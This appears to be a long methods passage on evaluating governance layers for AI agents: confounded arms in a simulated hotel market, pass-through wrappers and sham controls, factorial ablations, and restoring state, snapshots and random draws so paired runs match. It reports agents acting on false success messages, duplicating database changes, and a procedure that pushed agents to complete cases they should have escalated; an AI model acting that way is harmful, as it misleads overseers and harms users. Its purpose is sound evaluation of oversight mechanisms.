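Zhu and Chang (2026) found in *When Guardrails Look Effective* that their own promising result depended on a mismatch between the arms. In their simulated market, a seller agent questions a buyer agent for two rounds and then offers a hotel room with extras such as breakfast or late checkout. Each buyer has hidden values for the extras, a maximum price and an outside option (what the buyer would get by walking away). The platform can apply two rules. The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, maximum price, urgency and alternatives. The conduct rule allows only essentials in the mandatory package, so the buyer can decline everything else.

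The outcome was welfare, the total gain from a trade. It equals the purchase's value to the buyer minus the seller's cost and the value of the outside option. If a room worth 200 costs 100 to provide and the outside option is worth 20, welfare is 80 whether the price is 130 or 150. The lower price only moves 20 from the seller to the buyer.

In the first version, the two rules together seemed to raise welfare at all three model sizes. But adding the rules also changed how offers were made and chosen. Without the rules, the seller had to offer one bundle at one price, and the buyer could only accept or reject it. With them, the seller listed a base package and separately priced extras, and a program chose the best combination for the buyer. A buyer who wanted the room but not an expensive breakfast could therefore decline the breakfast and keep the room only with the rules in place.

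Zhu and Chang reran the same 30 buyer profiles in every arm, with the same offer format and the same program making the choices. After the software parsed an offer, only two switches, one for each rule, could change it.

| Model (Qwen2.5) | Welfare effect, different formats | Welfare effect, shared format | 95% interval for the shared format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
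| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The effect shrank by 92% for the smallest model and changed sign for the middle one. For the largest, it changed by only 5%, far less than the uncertainty in the corrected estimate, so the format made little visible difference there. Chance was a bigger problem, because each profile had only one dialogue per condition and a second could go quite differently.

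To measure how much results vary between dialogues with the same buyer and the same rules, the researchers took the four profiles with the largest gains from the corrected run of the 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged +229. They generated three new dialogues for each profile with the rules and three without, and averaged each set of three before comparing them, because repeated dialogues with one buyer don't count as separate buyers. The new effects were +83.7, −68.3, 0 and +135, with a mean of +37.6 and an interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some shrinkage was to be expected, since profiles picked for extreme results usually owe part of those results to luck. But differences between dialogues with the same buyer and the same rules still accounted for about half of the total variation.

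Zhu and Chang also checked whether the seller agent pursued the goal they had given it, since a rule against exploiting buyers can only be tested on a seller that tries to exploit them. In 18 dialogues, a seller told to comply earned an average profit of 25.8, and the standard "self-interested" seller earned 57.5. A seller under stronger pressure to make a profit asked more probing questions but earned only 33.8. With three buyer profiles, this lower profit could be due to chance, but Zhu and Chang had still not shown that the seller pursued profit.

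They then replaced the seller agent with two simple programs with known behaviour. One program always chose the most profitable offer. Without the rules, it kept all the gains for itself but still sold the efficient combination of extras, so welfare was already at its maximum. The rules gave buyers 44.0 more and took 68.5 from the seller, which lowered welfare by 24.5. The other program forced buyers to take up to two extras that cost more than they were worth. The rules again gave buyers 44.0 more but took only 25.3 from the seller, so welfare rose by 18.7. The test could therefore detect that the rules helped when the problem they solve was present. Measuring only buyers' gains would have shown the same benefit in both cases.

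The study concludes that its original estimate is invalid, meaning that a known design flaw rules out the claimed interpretation. The flaw is that the arms used different formats. The corrected estimate is inconclusive, meaning that the question is meaningful but the evidence can't yet settle it, because the estimate is too noisy and the seller's motives are unconfirmed. Neither label means that the rules have no effect.

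The study used only small models from one family. In the full set, 43 of the 60 simulated buyers had an outside option with negative value, so almost any deal was acceptable to them. With only two rounds of questions, there was also little private information for the rules to protect. The results are therefore weak evidence about real markets, but the flaw in the first version could occur with any model.

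### One sentence against a full procedure

In the hotel market, the rules came with a better format. When a layer consists entirely of text, the question is whether the agent needs all of it. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, placed an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task and changed nothing else about the agent. The procedure blocked no actions, so, like the written guidance in *AgentGuard*, it could affect the outcome only through how the agent responded to it.

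The tests used a benchmark of 75 simulated healthcare cases, divided equally among prior authorisation (a provider asks an insurer to approve treatment), utilisation management (the insurer reviews such requests) and care management (planning a patient's ongoing care). Each run received a partial score from 0 to 1 and passed only if it met every requirement.

On Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, the researchers compared the procedure with a one-sentence instruction. The instruction told the agent to re-read everything it had written to the system and confirm that the change was there.

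| Addition to the prompt | Mean partial score | Passes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 2 |
| Full procedure | 0.393 | 1 |
| Shortened procedure, about 1,200 characters | 0.478 | 2 |
| One sentence on checking writes | 0.590 | 4 |

The sentence did best, with twice as many passes, but that is a difference of only two cases and is far from statistically significant (p is about 0.75). The result is better read as a reason to include the sentence in future tests. In the refund example, a layer reads the account back before allowing a second payment. Instructing the agent to do the same might achieve much of the same benefit with almost no extra work, so a shop should try that on the direct path before adding a layer.

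Results for the full procedure varied with the model and the kind of case. The table shows changes in the mean partial score.

| Model | Prior authorisation | Utilisation management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | −0.114 | +0.077 | not reported |
| gpt-oss (120 billion) | +0.028 | −0.034 | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.056 | −0.248 | not reported |
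| Kimi 2.7-code | +0.056 | −0.021 | −0.188 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.014 | +0.006 | +0.007 |

Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 24% to 40% in prior authorisation and from 8% to 16% in utilisation management. Gemini's and Kimi's both rose from 12% to 32% in prior authorisation. Passes and partial scores can move in opposite directions. In care management, GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score rose slightly with the procedure while its passes fell from 6 to 2 out of 24.

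Johnson and Naimi explain the pattern by saying that a strong model has enough capacity to follow a long procedure and do the task as well, while a weaker model has too little left for the task. The Qwen3.6 results fit this explanation, since the agent scored lower with the full procedure than it did unaided, and slightly higher than unaided with the shortened version. But the versions differed in content as well as length, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, gained almost nothing.

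The samples were also small, with 5 to 25 cases per comparison and usually one run per case and condition. A gain of 16 points on 25 cases is a net gain of four cases. When the researchers repeated five borderline cases, the results of two changed. Even on a larger coding benchmark, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

The highest score in the study comes from a different layer and a different way of counting. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 general decision-making modules and a specification for each case, which listed what a complete answer had to contain under the case's policy and published standards. In prior authorisation, the agent then passed 84% of cases when software selected one of five attempts without seeing the answer key, and 68% with a single attempt. The ungoverned agent passed 24% with a single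 attempt, so the like-for-like gain is 44 points, not 60. A fair comparison at five attempts would give the ungoverned agent five attempts and the same selection method. Johnson and Naimi keep the two kinds of score separate for this reason.

The researchers had refined the case specifications by studying failures on the same 25 cases, so part of the gain might have come from tuning to the benchmark. With the case facts removed and the rest kept, the pass rate was 48%. Including the facts turned seven failures into passes and two passes into failures, which is too few changes to settle how much the facts add.

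The conditions didn't stay fixed throughout the study either. Johnson and Naimi found that a paragraph in the procedure pushed agents to complete cases they should have denied or escalated. They rewrote it midway, so earlier and later results come from different versions of the procedure. In care management, the provider withdrew the model that played the patients, and a successor replaced it. The 56% result for the procedure and the 40% result for the case specifications there come from different simulated patients, so the gap may not be due to the layers.

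### Taking the layer apart

A pass-through wrapper separates the effect of a layer's checks from the effect of its packaging. It is the same software with the same prompt text, tool descriptions, parser and ordinary delay, but it approves every action. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 scenarios on the direct path, 72 through the wrapper and 75 through the full layer. The full layer adds 15 successes, of which 12 come from the packaging and 3 from the checks. Someone who compared only the direct path with the full layer would have credited the checks with all 15.

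However, a wrapper that never refuses can't reproduce the effect of being interrupted. Any message that arrives at the right moment may make an agent stop and reconsider, regardless of its content. Agarwal and Jain tested this with a sham that sent messages at the same moments as the real rules but gave general advice to review the work. The real rules told the agent, for example, to restart a server so that it would keep running after the session ended. The results below are from 14 tasks where the rules applied, with two attempts each.

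| Condition | Successes out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No rules | 11 |
| Real rules | 17 |
| Sham with the same timing | 10 |
| General instruction to verify, on every task | 11 |
| General instruction to reconsider, on every task | 12 |

The sham intervened in 26 of its 28 attempts and didn't help, so the content of the rules probably matters more than the interruption. The real rules had a 25-point advantage over the sham, with a 95% interval from 7.1 to 46.4 and p = 0.061. The agent's behaviour supports the same explanation, since it took the desired corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules and 13 of 24 with the sham. The sham didn't match the real rules perfectly, because some real rules blocked an action while the sham only gave advice. The researchers developed the rules on these tasks and co-founded the company that sells the software for such rules.

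Neutral text can change an agent's behavior. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested whether a simulated financial agent stays closer to its mandate when software repeats the mandate at every step. Irrelevant legal boilerplate of the same length, in the same position, caused a small but detectable change (p = 0.041). Repeating the mandate had an effect about ten times as large. Without the boilerplate arm, readers would not know how much of that effect came from simply adding text.

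Testers can apply the same idea to a single message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) studies how messages from one agent affect the safety of another. It freezes everything up to the message, then delivers the original, hides it, or replaces it with neutral text with the same number of words. In another condition, the original arrives only after the second agent has committed to its action, too late to change it. Someone testing a governance layer could vary refusal messages in the same way.

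To learn how much each component contributes, the tester can switch off one at a time. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, full control gave a success rate of 82.2%. Bypassing the software that mediates the agent's actions lowered it by 9.3 points, and removing the fail-safe defaults lowered it by 7.1. A tester who lifts a limit can still score each run against it to detect overruns, as the grid assistant's tests do with their limit of five steps.

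Switching off components one at a time can mislead when two of them do the same job. Suppose the refund layer both looks for earlier payments and adds an idempotency key, and either one alone prevents a double payment. Removing only one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but if both are removed, the customer is paid twice and gets 160 dollars.

A two-by-two design catches this, because it runs all four combinations: neither component, only the first, only the second, and both. Write Y with a subscript for the outcome of each combination. The interaction is

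I = Y_both − Y_first − Y_second + Y_neither.

In the refund case, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second protection adds nothing once the first is in place. A positive value means that the components' combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. In the corrected hotel market, each rule alone slightly lowered welfare for the 14-billion-parameter model (by 3.5 and 8.4), while the two together raised it by 23.8, an interaction of +35.8. The interaction was close to zero for the smaller models, and the +35.8 may be noise because each buyer had only one dialogue per condition.

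Johnson and Naimi used the same design on gpt-oss to test the procedure combined with a higher reasoning level. In prior authorisation, each raised the partial score by about 0.05 and both together raised it by 0.099, so the effects added up. In care management, using both did worse than using neither, and the number of cases the agent finished fell from 3 or 4 out of 25 to none. Such designs grow quickly, since three components already need eight arms.

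The test bench also needs checking. A positive control is a scenario where the layer must help if everything works. For example, the reply to a refund request is lost, a scripted agent always retries, and the payment service doesn't recognise repeated requests. If that pair gives D = 0, the fault may not have occurred, the layer may have been switched off, or the scorer may have read the agent's message instead of the account. The hotel study's wasteful seller program served as a positive control. Scenarios that give the layer nothing to do are also useful, because a large gap between the arms would point to some other difference between them. Agarwal and Jain included 16 tasks on which none of their rules stepped in, and found 21 successes out of 32 with the rules and 20 without.

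### When the whole package is the treatment

A practical objection is that nobody installs a pass-through wrapper. The shop will get the rules, prompt text, tools and delays together, so it should measure their joint effect. Testing them separately can mislead if they work only in combination. For example, a refusal may work only with its accompanying message, because the agent needs that message to recover.

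The objection is right when the decision is whether to buy. If the arms can't share a format, Zhu and Chang recommend naming the format change as part of the intervention. Their first comparison was invalid as a test of the two rules alone, but it could have been a legitimate, if noisy, test of a redesigned marketplace with optional extras, an automatic chooser and the two rules. A test of the whole package should still exclude differences that won't come with the product, such as a newer model, a less busy server or a more generous scorer in the governed arm.

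The buyer also has to choose the right alternative for comparison, which depends on the decision being made. If the shop could improve its direct path with one sentence or clearer tool descriptions, the buyer should compare the package with that improved version.

| Question | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Should the shop install this package? | Current direct path and full package |
| Would a cheap change do as well? | Direct path with the cheap change and full package |
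| Do the checks themselves help? | Pass-through wrapper and full package |
| Can the vendor drop a component? | Full package with and without it |
| Do two components need each other? | All four combinations of the two |

The joint effect is also specific to one version of the package. If the vendor later shortens the prompt text, a shop that has measured only the joint effect has to test again, but one that has also run the pass-through wrapper knows whether the text mattered. The wrapper is usually the best choice for a tester who can add only one arm, because the same runs then give both the effect of the whole package and the part that comes from its checks.

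## Starting both runs from the same state

A pair with perfectly matched arms can still produce a wrong result if its two runs start from different states. The tester has to restore more than the shop's database, because a refund also depends on things outside it, such as the date and whatever the layer has stored from earlier requests. The table lists each part the tester has to restore and what can go wrong in the refund example without it.

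| Part of the state | What can happen if the tester doesn't restore it |
|---|---|
| Databases and files | The second run finds the first run's refund and stops. |
| Clock | The order is now 31 days old, and the shop accepts refunds for only 30. |
| Caches | The payment service answers from memory and returns the balance from the first run. |
| Running programs and open connections | The agent's login session has expired, so its first call fails. |
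| Position of each random stream | A different reply goes missing, or none does. |
| The agent's visible history | The agent still sees the refund from the first run and closes the case. |
| The layer's own memory | A layer that blocks repeats from its log alone finds the first run's request there and blocks the only legitimate refund. |

Stale layer memory affects only the governed arm, so it biases the result rather than adding noise. The direct run still leaves the customer with 160 dollars, but the governed run now leaves the customer with nothing. D is 0 when it should be 1.

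The parts of the starting state also have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' working environments, explains that restoring only the files can leave a running program holding the contents of files that no longer exist. Restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since it was saved. Coding agents such as SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the code with Git but not the running programs, so the programs can end up out of step with the code.

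*TenonAgent* (2026) lists strict conditions under which restoring files alone is enough for its own recovery method. Each action must run as a new process and fully end, and later actions must not need a background program, an open connection or a live interpreter session. All lasting changes must be in known folders, and the conversation with the model must be stored elsewhere. If a task breaks these conditions, the method leaves the environment running. A simple refund agent could meet the conditions, but a payment service that keeps balances in memory would not.

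### Reset, copy or replay

A fresh reset rebuilds the environment from its original files. It is the simplest method and suits pairs that branch at the start of a task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried it on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, starting each of 10 tasks five times. All 50 starts matched, including their full databases. But a reset cannot reach a state in the middle of a task, and it fails if the setup depends on something that changes, such as today's date.

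A snapshot can save the state partway through a run, but common tools save only part of it. With Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, the tester has to stop the container, save its files and restart it, which loses everything in memory. The Unix function *fork* copies a program's memory but only one of its threads, so the copy of a program with several threads may crash or hang. The tool CRIU saves whole groups of processes, but it writes all their memory to disk and needs special privileges to restore them.

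*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to copy a whole running container, including its memory, files and internal network. The copies share each piece of memory until one of them changes it, so copying a chip-design session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5. A random number generator inside the container stores its position in the random sequence in memory, so the copy should include that position. The copy would not include a governance layer or payment service on another machine.

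The remaining method is to start from a fresh reset and execute the recorded actions again up to the branch point, without calling the model. This moves caches and random streams forward as the original run did, but it fails if any step turns out differently the second time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for replaying a recorded start faithfully:

- The task, setup and code are the same.
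- The system's internal steps always give the same result for the same inputs.
- The log contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the state.
- The replay checks each request against the log before it returns the recorded result.

Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover network delays or the time on the clock. A layer that cancels a request after one minute could therefore behave differently in the replay.

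Repeating an agent's earlier actions may also repeat their effects on the outside world, such as a real refund. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by taking earlier model and tool responses from a log and restoring the files from a saved version. It makes its first real model call at the branch point.

Some testers check only that both arms repeated the same actions. In a 2026 study of agents that summarise their own history, Min and colleagues rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points and compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that these hashes covered the task, the branch point and the code to repeat, but not the resulting state. If a step depends on chance, repeating the same code can produce a different state. In their own short tests on AppWorld, they found no such step, but nobody has measured whether the 590 pairs of states matched.

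### Identical snapshots that behave differently

Comparing the states themselves is better, but it can also miss an error, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found on AgentCE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent fills gaps in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by querying tools that can fail at random. The researchers replaced the model with a script that contained the right answers and retried failed calls, up to ten attempts per gap, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

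The researchers took snapshots in 24 states, which covered six subject areas, tasks with 5 or 21 gaps, and points one third and two thirds of the way through. They restored each snapshot five times. The copies' hashes always matched, and in a separate check the same comparison had caught all 45 small changes that the researchers planted. But once the copies continued, they differed from one another in 17 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 22 when 20% failed. The tool failures came from one random stream that the whole program shared, and the snapshot didn't record the stream's position.

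One remedy is to give every restored copy the same seed as the live run (the original run, which continued without interruption). The table shows how often copies seeded this way differed from the live run.

| How the run reached the branch point | Differed from the live run, 5% tool failures | Differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
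| Recorded actions executed again | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

With the same seed, the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates, even where all five differed from the live run. Suppose the live run has used 12 random draws when the tester takes the snapshot. The live run continues with draw 13, but each copy starts in a new process with the same seed, so it begins at draw 1. All five copies therefore meet the same failures, from the beginning of the sequence.

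Comparing copies cannot reveal an error that they all share, so the tester needs a reference that didn't come from the snapshot, either the live run itself or a state rebuilt from the recorded actions. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the seed hardly helped the copies match the live run. The seeded copies differed in 38% and 83% of states, compared with the roughly 45% and 84% that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for unrelated random sequences.

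The final grades never differed in any condition, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded. A tester who looked only at final grades would have concluded that the snapshots were perfect. A real agent might give up or try another tool after one extra failure, but the experiment included no model, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

In a paired test, the comparison between the arms is still fair if both start from the same restored copy, or from two copies with the same wrong position, but the tester loses the link to the original run. This matters when, for example, the shop wants to know whether the layer would have prevented last Tuesday's double payment. The reply that went missing on Tuesday may arrive normally in the restored runs, and then there is no double payment to prevent.

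Reusing one seed everywhere also reduces the variety of tool failures. When the researchers did this, the 24 live runs contained only four different patterns of failures, so many scenarios tested the same pattern. The benchmark's standard runner also runs several tasks in parallel, all taking draws from one random stream, so which task gets which draw depends on timing, regardless of the seed.

### Measuring the match

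A replay certificate is a measurement of how often runs from a restored state agree with a reference run. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) obtained one in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* before a study described below. For each state, they required five restored copies and one live continuation to reach the same final state and grade. All 200 AgentCE-Bench states and all 20 AppWorld states passed.

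A perfect score on a small sample does not rule out frequent errors. If the true agreement rate is r, the chance that n independent states all pass is rⁿ. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the r that makes this chance 2.5%. It is 98.2% for 200 states but only 83.2% for 20, since 0.832²⁰ is about 0.025. A certificate from 20 states is therefore consistent with errors in about one state in six.

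A certificate also covers only the parts of the state that the test run used. Every snapshot in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's first check passed when random tool failures were switched off, because nothing drew from the random stream whose position was missing from the snapshots. Similarly, a script that never reads the date can't show whether the clock is right.

The two researchers found a different fault in AppWorld. They copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the databases it held in memory and gave no error message. They discovered this only by comparing the restored contents with the saved ones. After they cleared the databases in memory, all 25 restored copies across five tasks matched. With the same fault in the refund test, a tester could restore the account to zero and the second run would still read 160 dollars.

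Qiu, Li and Wang (2026) replay experiments in ChemWorld, a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, by resubmitting every recorded action, including the ones that failed. They compare all observations, rewards and events with no tolerance for numerical differences, and every replay they report matched. In one experiment, the replay reproduced all 19 actions: a first action that failed because the mixture had not yet separated, and the 18 that then completed the work.

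After a failed action, ChemWorld also restores the position of the random stream that generates measurement noise, so the failure doesn't change later measurements. A governance test needs the same protection because if a blocked call uses a different number of random draws from a call that goes through, every later draw in that run shifts, unless the tester ties each draw to its own event.

The same system also supports paired tests of the chemistry. Qiu and colleagues changed one hidden law at a time in six pairs of worlds, keeping the actions and noise the same within each pair. This measures a fixed-list effect, because no agent could react to the change. One agent also ran a 15-step experiment in ChemWorld, and its actions replayed exactly, though the agent might not choose them again. The replay guarantee covers the recorded actions on the same software version, and may not hold on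 another type of computer.

### Exact replay or equal distributions

Repeating the agent's choices is much harder when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent requests to such a hosted model again, byte for byte and with the same seed. Of the 56 calls in the repeated episodes, only four could be compared with the originals, because the runs had already diverged by the other 52. None of the four gave the same response. Four pairs are very few, and the provider or an intermediary may have ignored the seed. On a model server that Pakhomov and Nijkamp controlled, all 34 repeated calls and both complete episodes matched exactly.

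Providers also change their models over time. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats the same prompt sent a month later as a new experiment and doesn't guarantee exact replay of hosted models.

Whether a tester needs exact replay depends on the claim. A tester who claims that the layer prevented this particular double payment needs it, because otherwise another difference between the runs could explain the result. The claim that the layer prevents double payments in 3% of refunds requires only that each result is as likely in restored runs as in live runs. A tester with a hosted model will usually have to make this second kind of claim.

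Testing whether restored and live runs have equal distributions requires repeated runs of each and a maximum acceptable difference chosen in advance. Finding no statistically significant difference between the two success rates isn't enough, because a small sample would rarely show one. Suppose the tester accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points and success is near 70%. Estimating the difference to within 3 points takes about 1,800 independent runs on each side, because 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,800) is about 0.03. If the model server allows exact replay, checking a few hundred states takes less compute.

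### When the history and the world disagree

A restore can also go wrong when it returns the environment to an earlier state but leaves the agent's history unchanged. For example, the history may include a refund that no longer appears in the customer's account. Pakhomov and colleagues deliberately created such mismatches in AppWorld to measure their effect.

The researchers let GPT-5.5 work on a task until it first successfully changed an app's data, and used only tasks that were still unfinished at that point. They then either kept the app's success message or replaced it with an error message stating that no data had changed. Independently of the message, they set the database to its state before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from all four combinations, giving 1,040 runs across 65 groups of related tasks. The table shows how many runs completed the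 whole task.

| Message in the agent's history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the message was true, the success rate was 45.4% or 48.8%. A false success message lowered it by 16.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.6 to 24.6), and a false failure message lowered it by 10.4 points (3.5 to 17.7).

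The models' behaviour helps explain the losses. After a false success message, they repeated the original request in only 53% of runs, so the change may have remained missing in many of the others. After a false failure message, they sometimes made the change twice, as with the double refund. In tasks where the change added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact duplicate in 51% of runs after the false failure message and 4% after the true success message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19% and 11%.

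The researchers repeated the test with six more models, bringing the total to eight. For six of the eight, the effect of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was in the database. Part of this effect could come from how the messages were worded rather than whether they were true, because the error message explicitly stated that nothing had changed, and some success messages included useful details, such as the number of a sent email.

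The restore was also incomplete, because every run began in a new Python session without the variables the first agent had created. All four combinations had this gap, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the success rates may differ from those of an uninterrupted agent. When the researchers later reran the recorded code, all 1,040 results were the same, but three final databases differed from the originals, each in a delivery time the app had drawn at random.

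If a faulty restore put only one arm into such a mismatch, the tester could wrongly attribute a difference of 10 to 17 points to the path. That is well above the 3.8 points by which the *LEANGUARD* guard lowered task success when it gave no reasons.

Cleaning up a confusing history before both runs start can change how well the agent performs. The same researchers tested this on AgentCE-Bench, in 319 states where an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in place and changed only the history. With a truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value, the next agent got 66% of the remaining gaps right, compared with 51% with a neutral note of the same length. Rewriting the earlier action as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both edited histories showed the correct value, but the rewritten action also made the mistake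 look already fixed.

Such situations arise even when testers don't create them. Agents declared 1,074 of the benchmark's original runs finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong value that a success message had confirmed. A test that starts from such a state should keep the disagreement between the history and the world, since the layer may have to deal with it in real use. Both arms need the same history and the same world. Changing either one is a separate treatment and needs its own arm.

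### What no snapshot can hold

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* notes that testers can usually save, reset and branch a purely software world, but can do this only partly when the test includes real hardware and usually not at all in a physical setting. It asks each connection to an outside system to declare which of these operations it supports. A test should not start if it needs an operation that is missing.

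Undoing the first run's actions does not reliably restore the starting state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, points out that payments and messages in outside systems often can't be literally undone. Suppose the first run pays the customer twice and the tester reverses both payments. The balance is right again, but the account now lists four transactions, and the customer may have received emails about them. An agent in the second run could read those transactions and act differently. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

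People can't be restored either, because a customer who has already answered a question remembers it. A tester can replay a customer's recorded answers, but only if the agent asks the same questions. If the governed agent asks the customer to confirm a refund and the direct agent never did, the recording contains no answer and the tester would have to invent one. A simulated customer can answer, but it adds another model whose memory and random draws the tester has to restore.

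Recorded tool responses have the same limit. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses isn't enough when the agent makes a different call, so the tester needs a rule for calls that have no match. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up recorded model responses by a hash of the entire request, including all instructions and messages. If a layer adds one sentence to the agent's instructions, no later model request in that run will match the recording.

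*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured how quickly recordings become useless when a tester changes the model partway through a run. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the original in about 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 35% and 6% in control runs without a switch. A tester who relied on the recording would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions against a state that never occurred. Adding a governance layer that approves every action may cause less divergence than switching models, but a refusal changes what the agent sees next and can also make the recording useless.

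The rule for handling unmatched calls can distort the comparison. Stopping the run and dropping the pair removes the cases in which the path changed the agent's behaviour, while returning an error adds a fault to one arm. The best option is a simulated service that holds the restored state and can respond to new calls, as AppWorld's apps do.

Sending unmatched calls to the real service is risky, and it can happen by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026), another paper on the recorder of that name, examined a replay mode that was meant to use stored responses but did so only for model calls and sent tool calls to the live systems. None of ten replays contacted a live model, but only two finished, and one test replay tried to connect to the real server named in its recording. If a shop replayed a refund run in this mode with working credentials, it could refund the customer twice.

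## Giving both runs the same random draws

Two runs that start from the same restored state and the same seed can still get different random draws for the same event. A seed fixes the order of the draws but not which event uses which draw. A governance layer often makes extra calls, and each one can use up a draw that another event would otherwise have used.

### One stream for everything

Suppose the refund test has a single random stream and every call takes the next number from it. A lookup or a refund fails if its number is below 0.05, and the agent gives up if a refund fails. The layer checks each refund against the shop's policy before passing it on, and the test bench uses a draw to decide how long the check takes. The first three draws are 0.62, 0.03 and 0.71.

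| Draw | Direct path | Governed path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | The order lookup works. | The order lookup works. |
| 0.03 | The refund fails. | The policy check finishes quickly. |
| 0.71 | Not used. | The refund works. |

The layer passed the refund on unchanged, but D is 1 because the layer's check used up the draw that made the refund fail on the direct path. If the draws had come in the order 0.62, 0.71, 0.03, the governed refund would have failed instead of the direct one, and D would be −1.

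If every scenario has its own seed, these errors cancel out on average, but the layer still seems to change the outcome in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. If the tester uses one seed for all scenarios, the errors don't cancel, because every task that begins with a lookup and a refund gets the same three draws, and the layer falsely appears to help each time.

### A draw for each operation

Giving the payment service and the layer separate streams solves part of the problem, because the policy check no longer takes a number meant for a refund. But all calls to the payment service still share one stream. If a message from the layer prompts the governed agent to check the customer's balance once more before paying, that extra call shifts every later draw for the service.

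A more reliable method computes each draw from the identity of the operation instead of taking the next number in a sequence. The bench hashes the scenario's seed, the service, the type of operation, the order number and the attempt number together, then converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The first attempt to refund order 1042 now gets 0.03 on both paths, however many calls came before it. Both refunds fail and D is 0, which is correct for a layer that changed nothing.

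The key has to include the attempt number, because otherwise a refund that failed once would fail on every retry. It also has to leave out anything that the path changes, such as the time of the call or an approval code that the layer attaches. Some actions have no counterpart in the other run. If the governed agent pays 80 dollars as two refunds of 40, the tester could defensibly treat the first as the same operation as the direct agent's single refund, or as a different one. The tester should therefore settle the rule before seeing any results.

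### Twin tasks in a payment benchmark

Abhishek Sharma (2026) ran into this problem while building *FinalityBench*, a benchmark for agents that handle payment exceptions. The agent works for a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank statement temporarily disagree about an order. The merchant has asked the processor to collect the customer's money (a "capture"), which may or may not arrive. The agent has eight simulated minutes before the shipping deadline. It can read the four systems, wait, resubmit the capture, ship the goods, refund the customer or pass the case to a person. It can also request an authoritative answer on the capture, but the reply is "unknown" until the outcome exists.

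Of the 321 tasks, 90 form 45 twin pairs. When the agent takes over, both twins show the same state in all four systems and the same authoritative answer, "unknown". Later, the money arrives in one twin and the capture fails permanently in the other, so the correct final action differs. Like the hidden worlds in *RetryBench*, the twins vary the world rather than the execution path. They still need the same control over randomness, because only the outcome of the capture may differ.

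The original code lost that control because it drew random numbers only for messages that a system was due to receive. A successful capture sends a message to all four systems, while a failed capture sends a message to only one, so the twins used different numbers of draws. Sharma moved the draw ahead of the step that looks up the recipients. The twins still didn't match, because the program drew the timing of duplicate messages inside a loop that also ran only for messages with a recipient. This gave the twins different delays when an agent read a system.

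Reordering caused the same problem. The program took one draw from the shared stream for each pair of neighbouring messages to decide whether to swap them, and the twins had different numbers of pairs. Sharma tied each draw to the identities of the two messages, so it no longer depended on how many other messages there were. The last of the four corrections made the comparison between the twins ignore task identifiers. The program had compared the twins' raw views and always found a difference, because each task has its own identifiers.

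Before the corrections, Sharma kept trying new seeds for each pair, looking for twins that matched under all five seeds used in the evaluation. An average of 47 attempts per pair produced only one valid pair out of 45. After the corrections, all 45 pairs matched on the first attempt.

*FinalityBench* also had the single-seed error. An early version used the evaluation seed instead of each task's own seed, so all 321 tasks lost the same message. Three programs scored zero, which for some time looked like a fault in those programs. The current version combines the two seeds.

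With valid twins, Sharma could test whether a program that decides well differs from one that guesses well. Sharma ran eight hand-written programs that used no language model, plus a reference program, on every task under five seeds. The reference knew in advance when and how the capture would end. A program's loss is how many dollars worse off it left the merchant than the reference did.

| Program | Exactly right, all tasks | Rank | Mean loss on twins | Rank |
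|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for an authoritative answer before any irreversible action | 85.4% | 1 | $103.91 | 1 |
| Ships at the first sign of payment | 65.7% | 2 | $253.53 | 8 |
| Alternates between reading and acting | 54.0% | 3 | $116.97 | 2 (tied) |
| The same, with a second look before irreversible actions | 53.5% | 4 | $116.97 | 2 (tied) |
| Follows a fixed polling procedure | 34.0% | 5 | $146.69 | 4 |
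| Follows the majority of the four systems | 33.5% | 6 | $171.02 | 5 |
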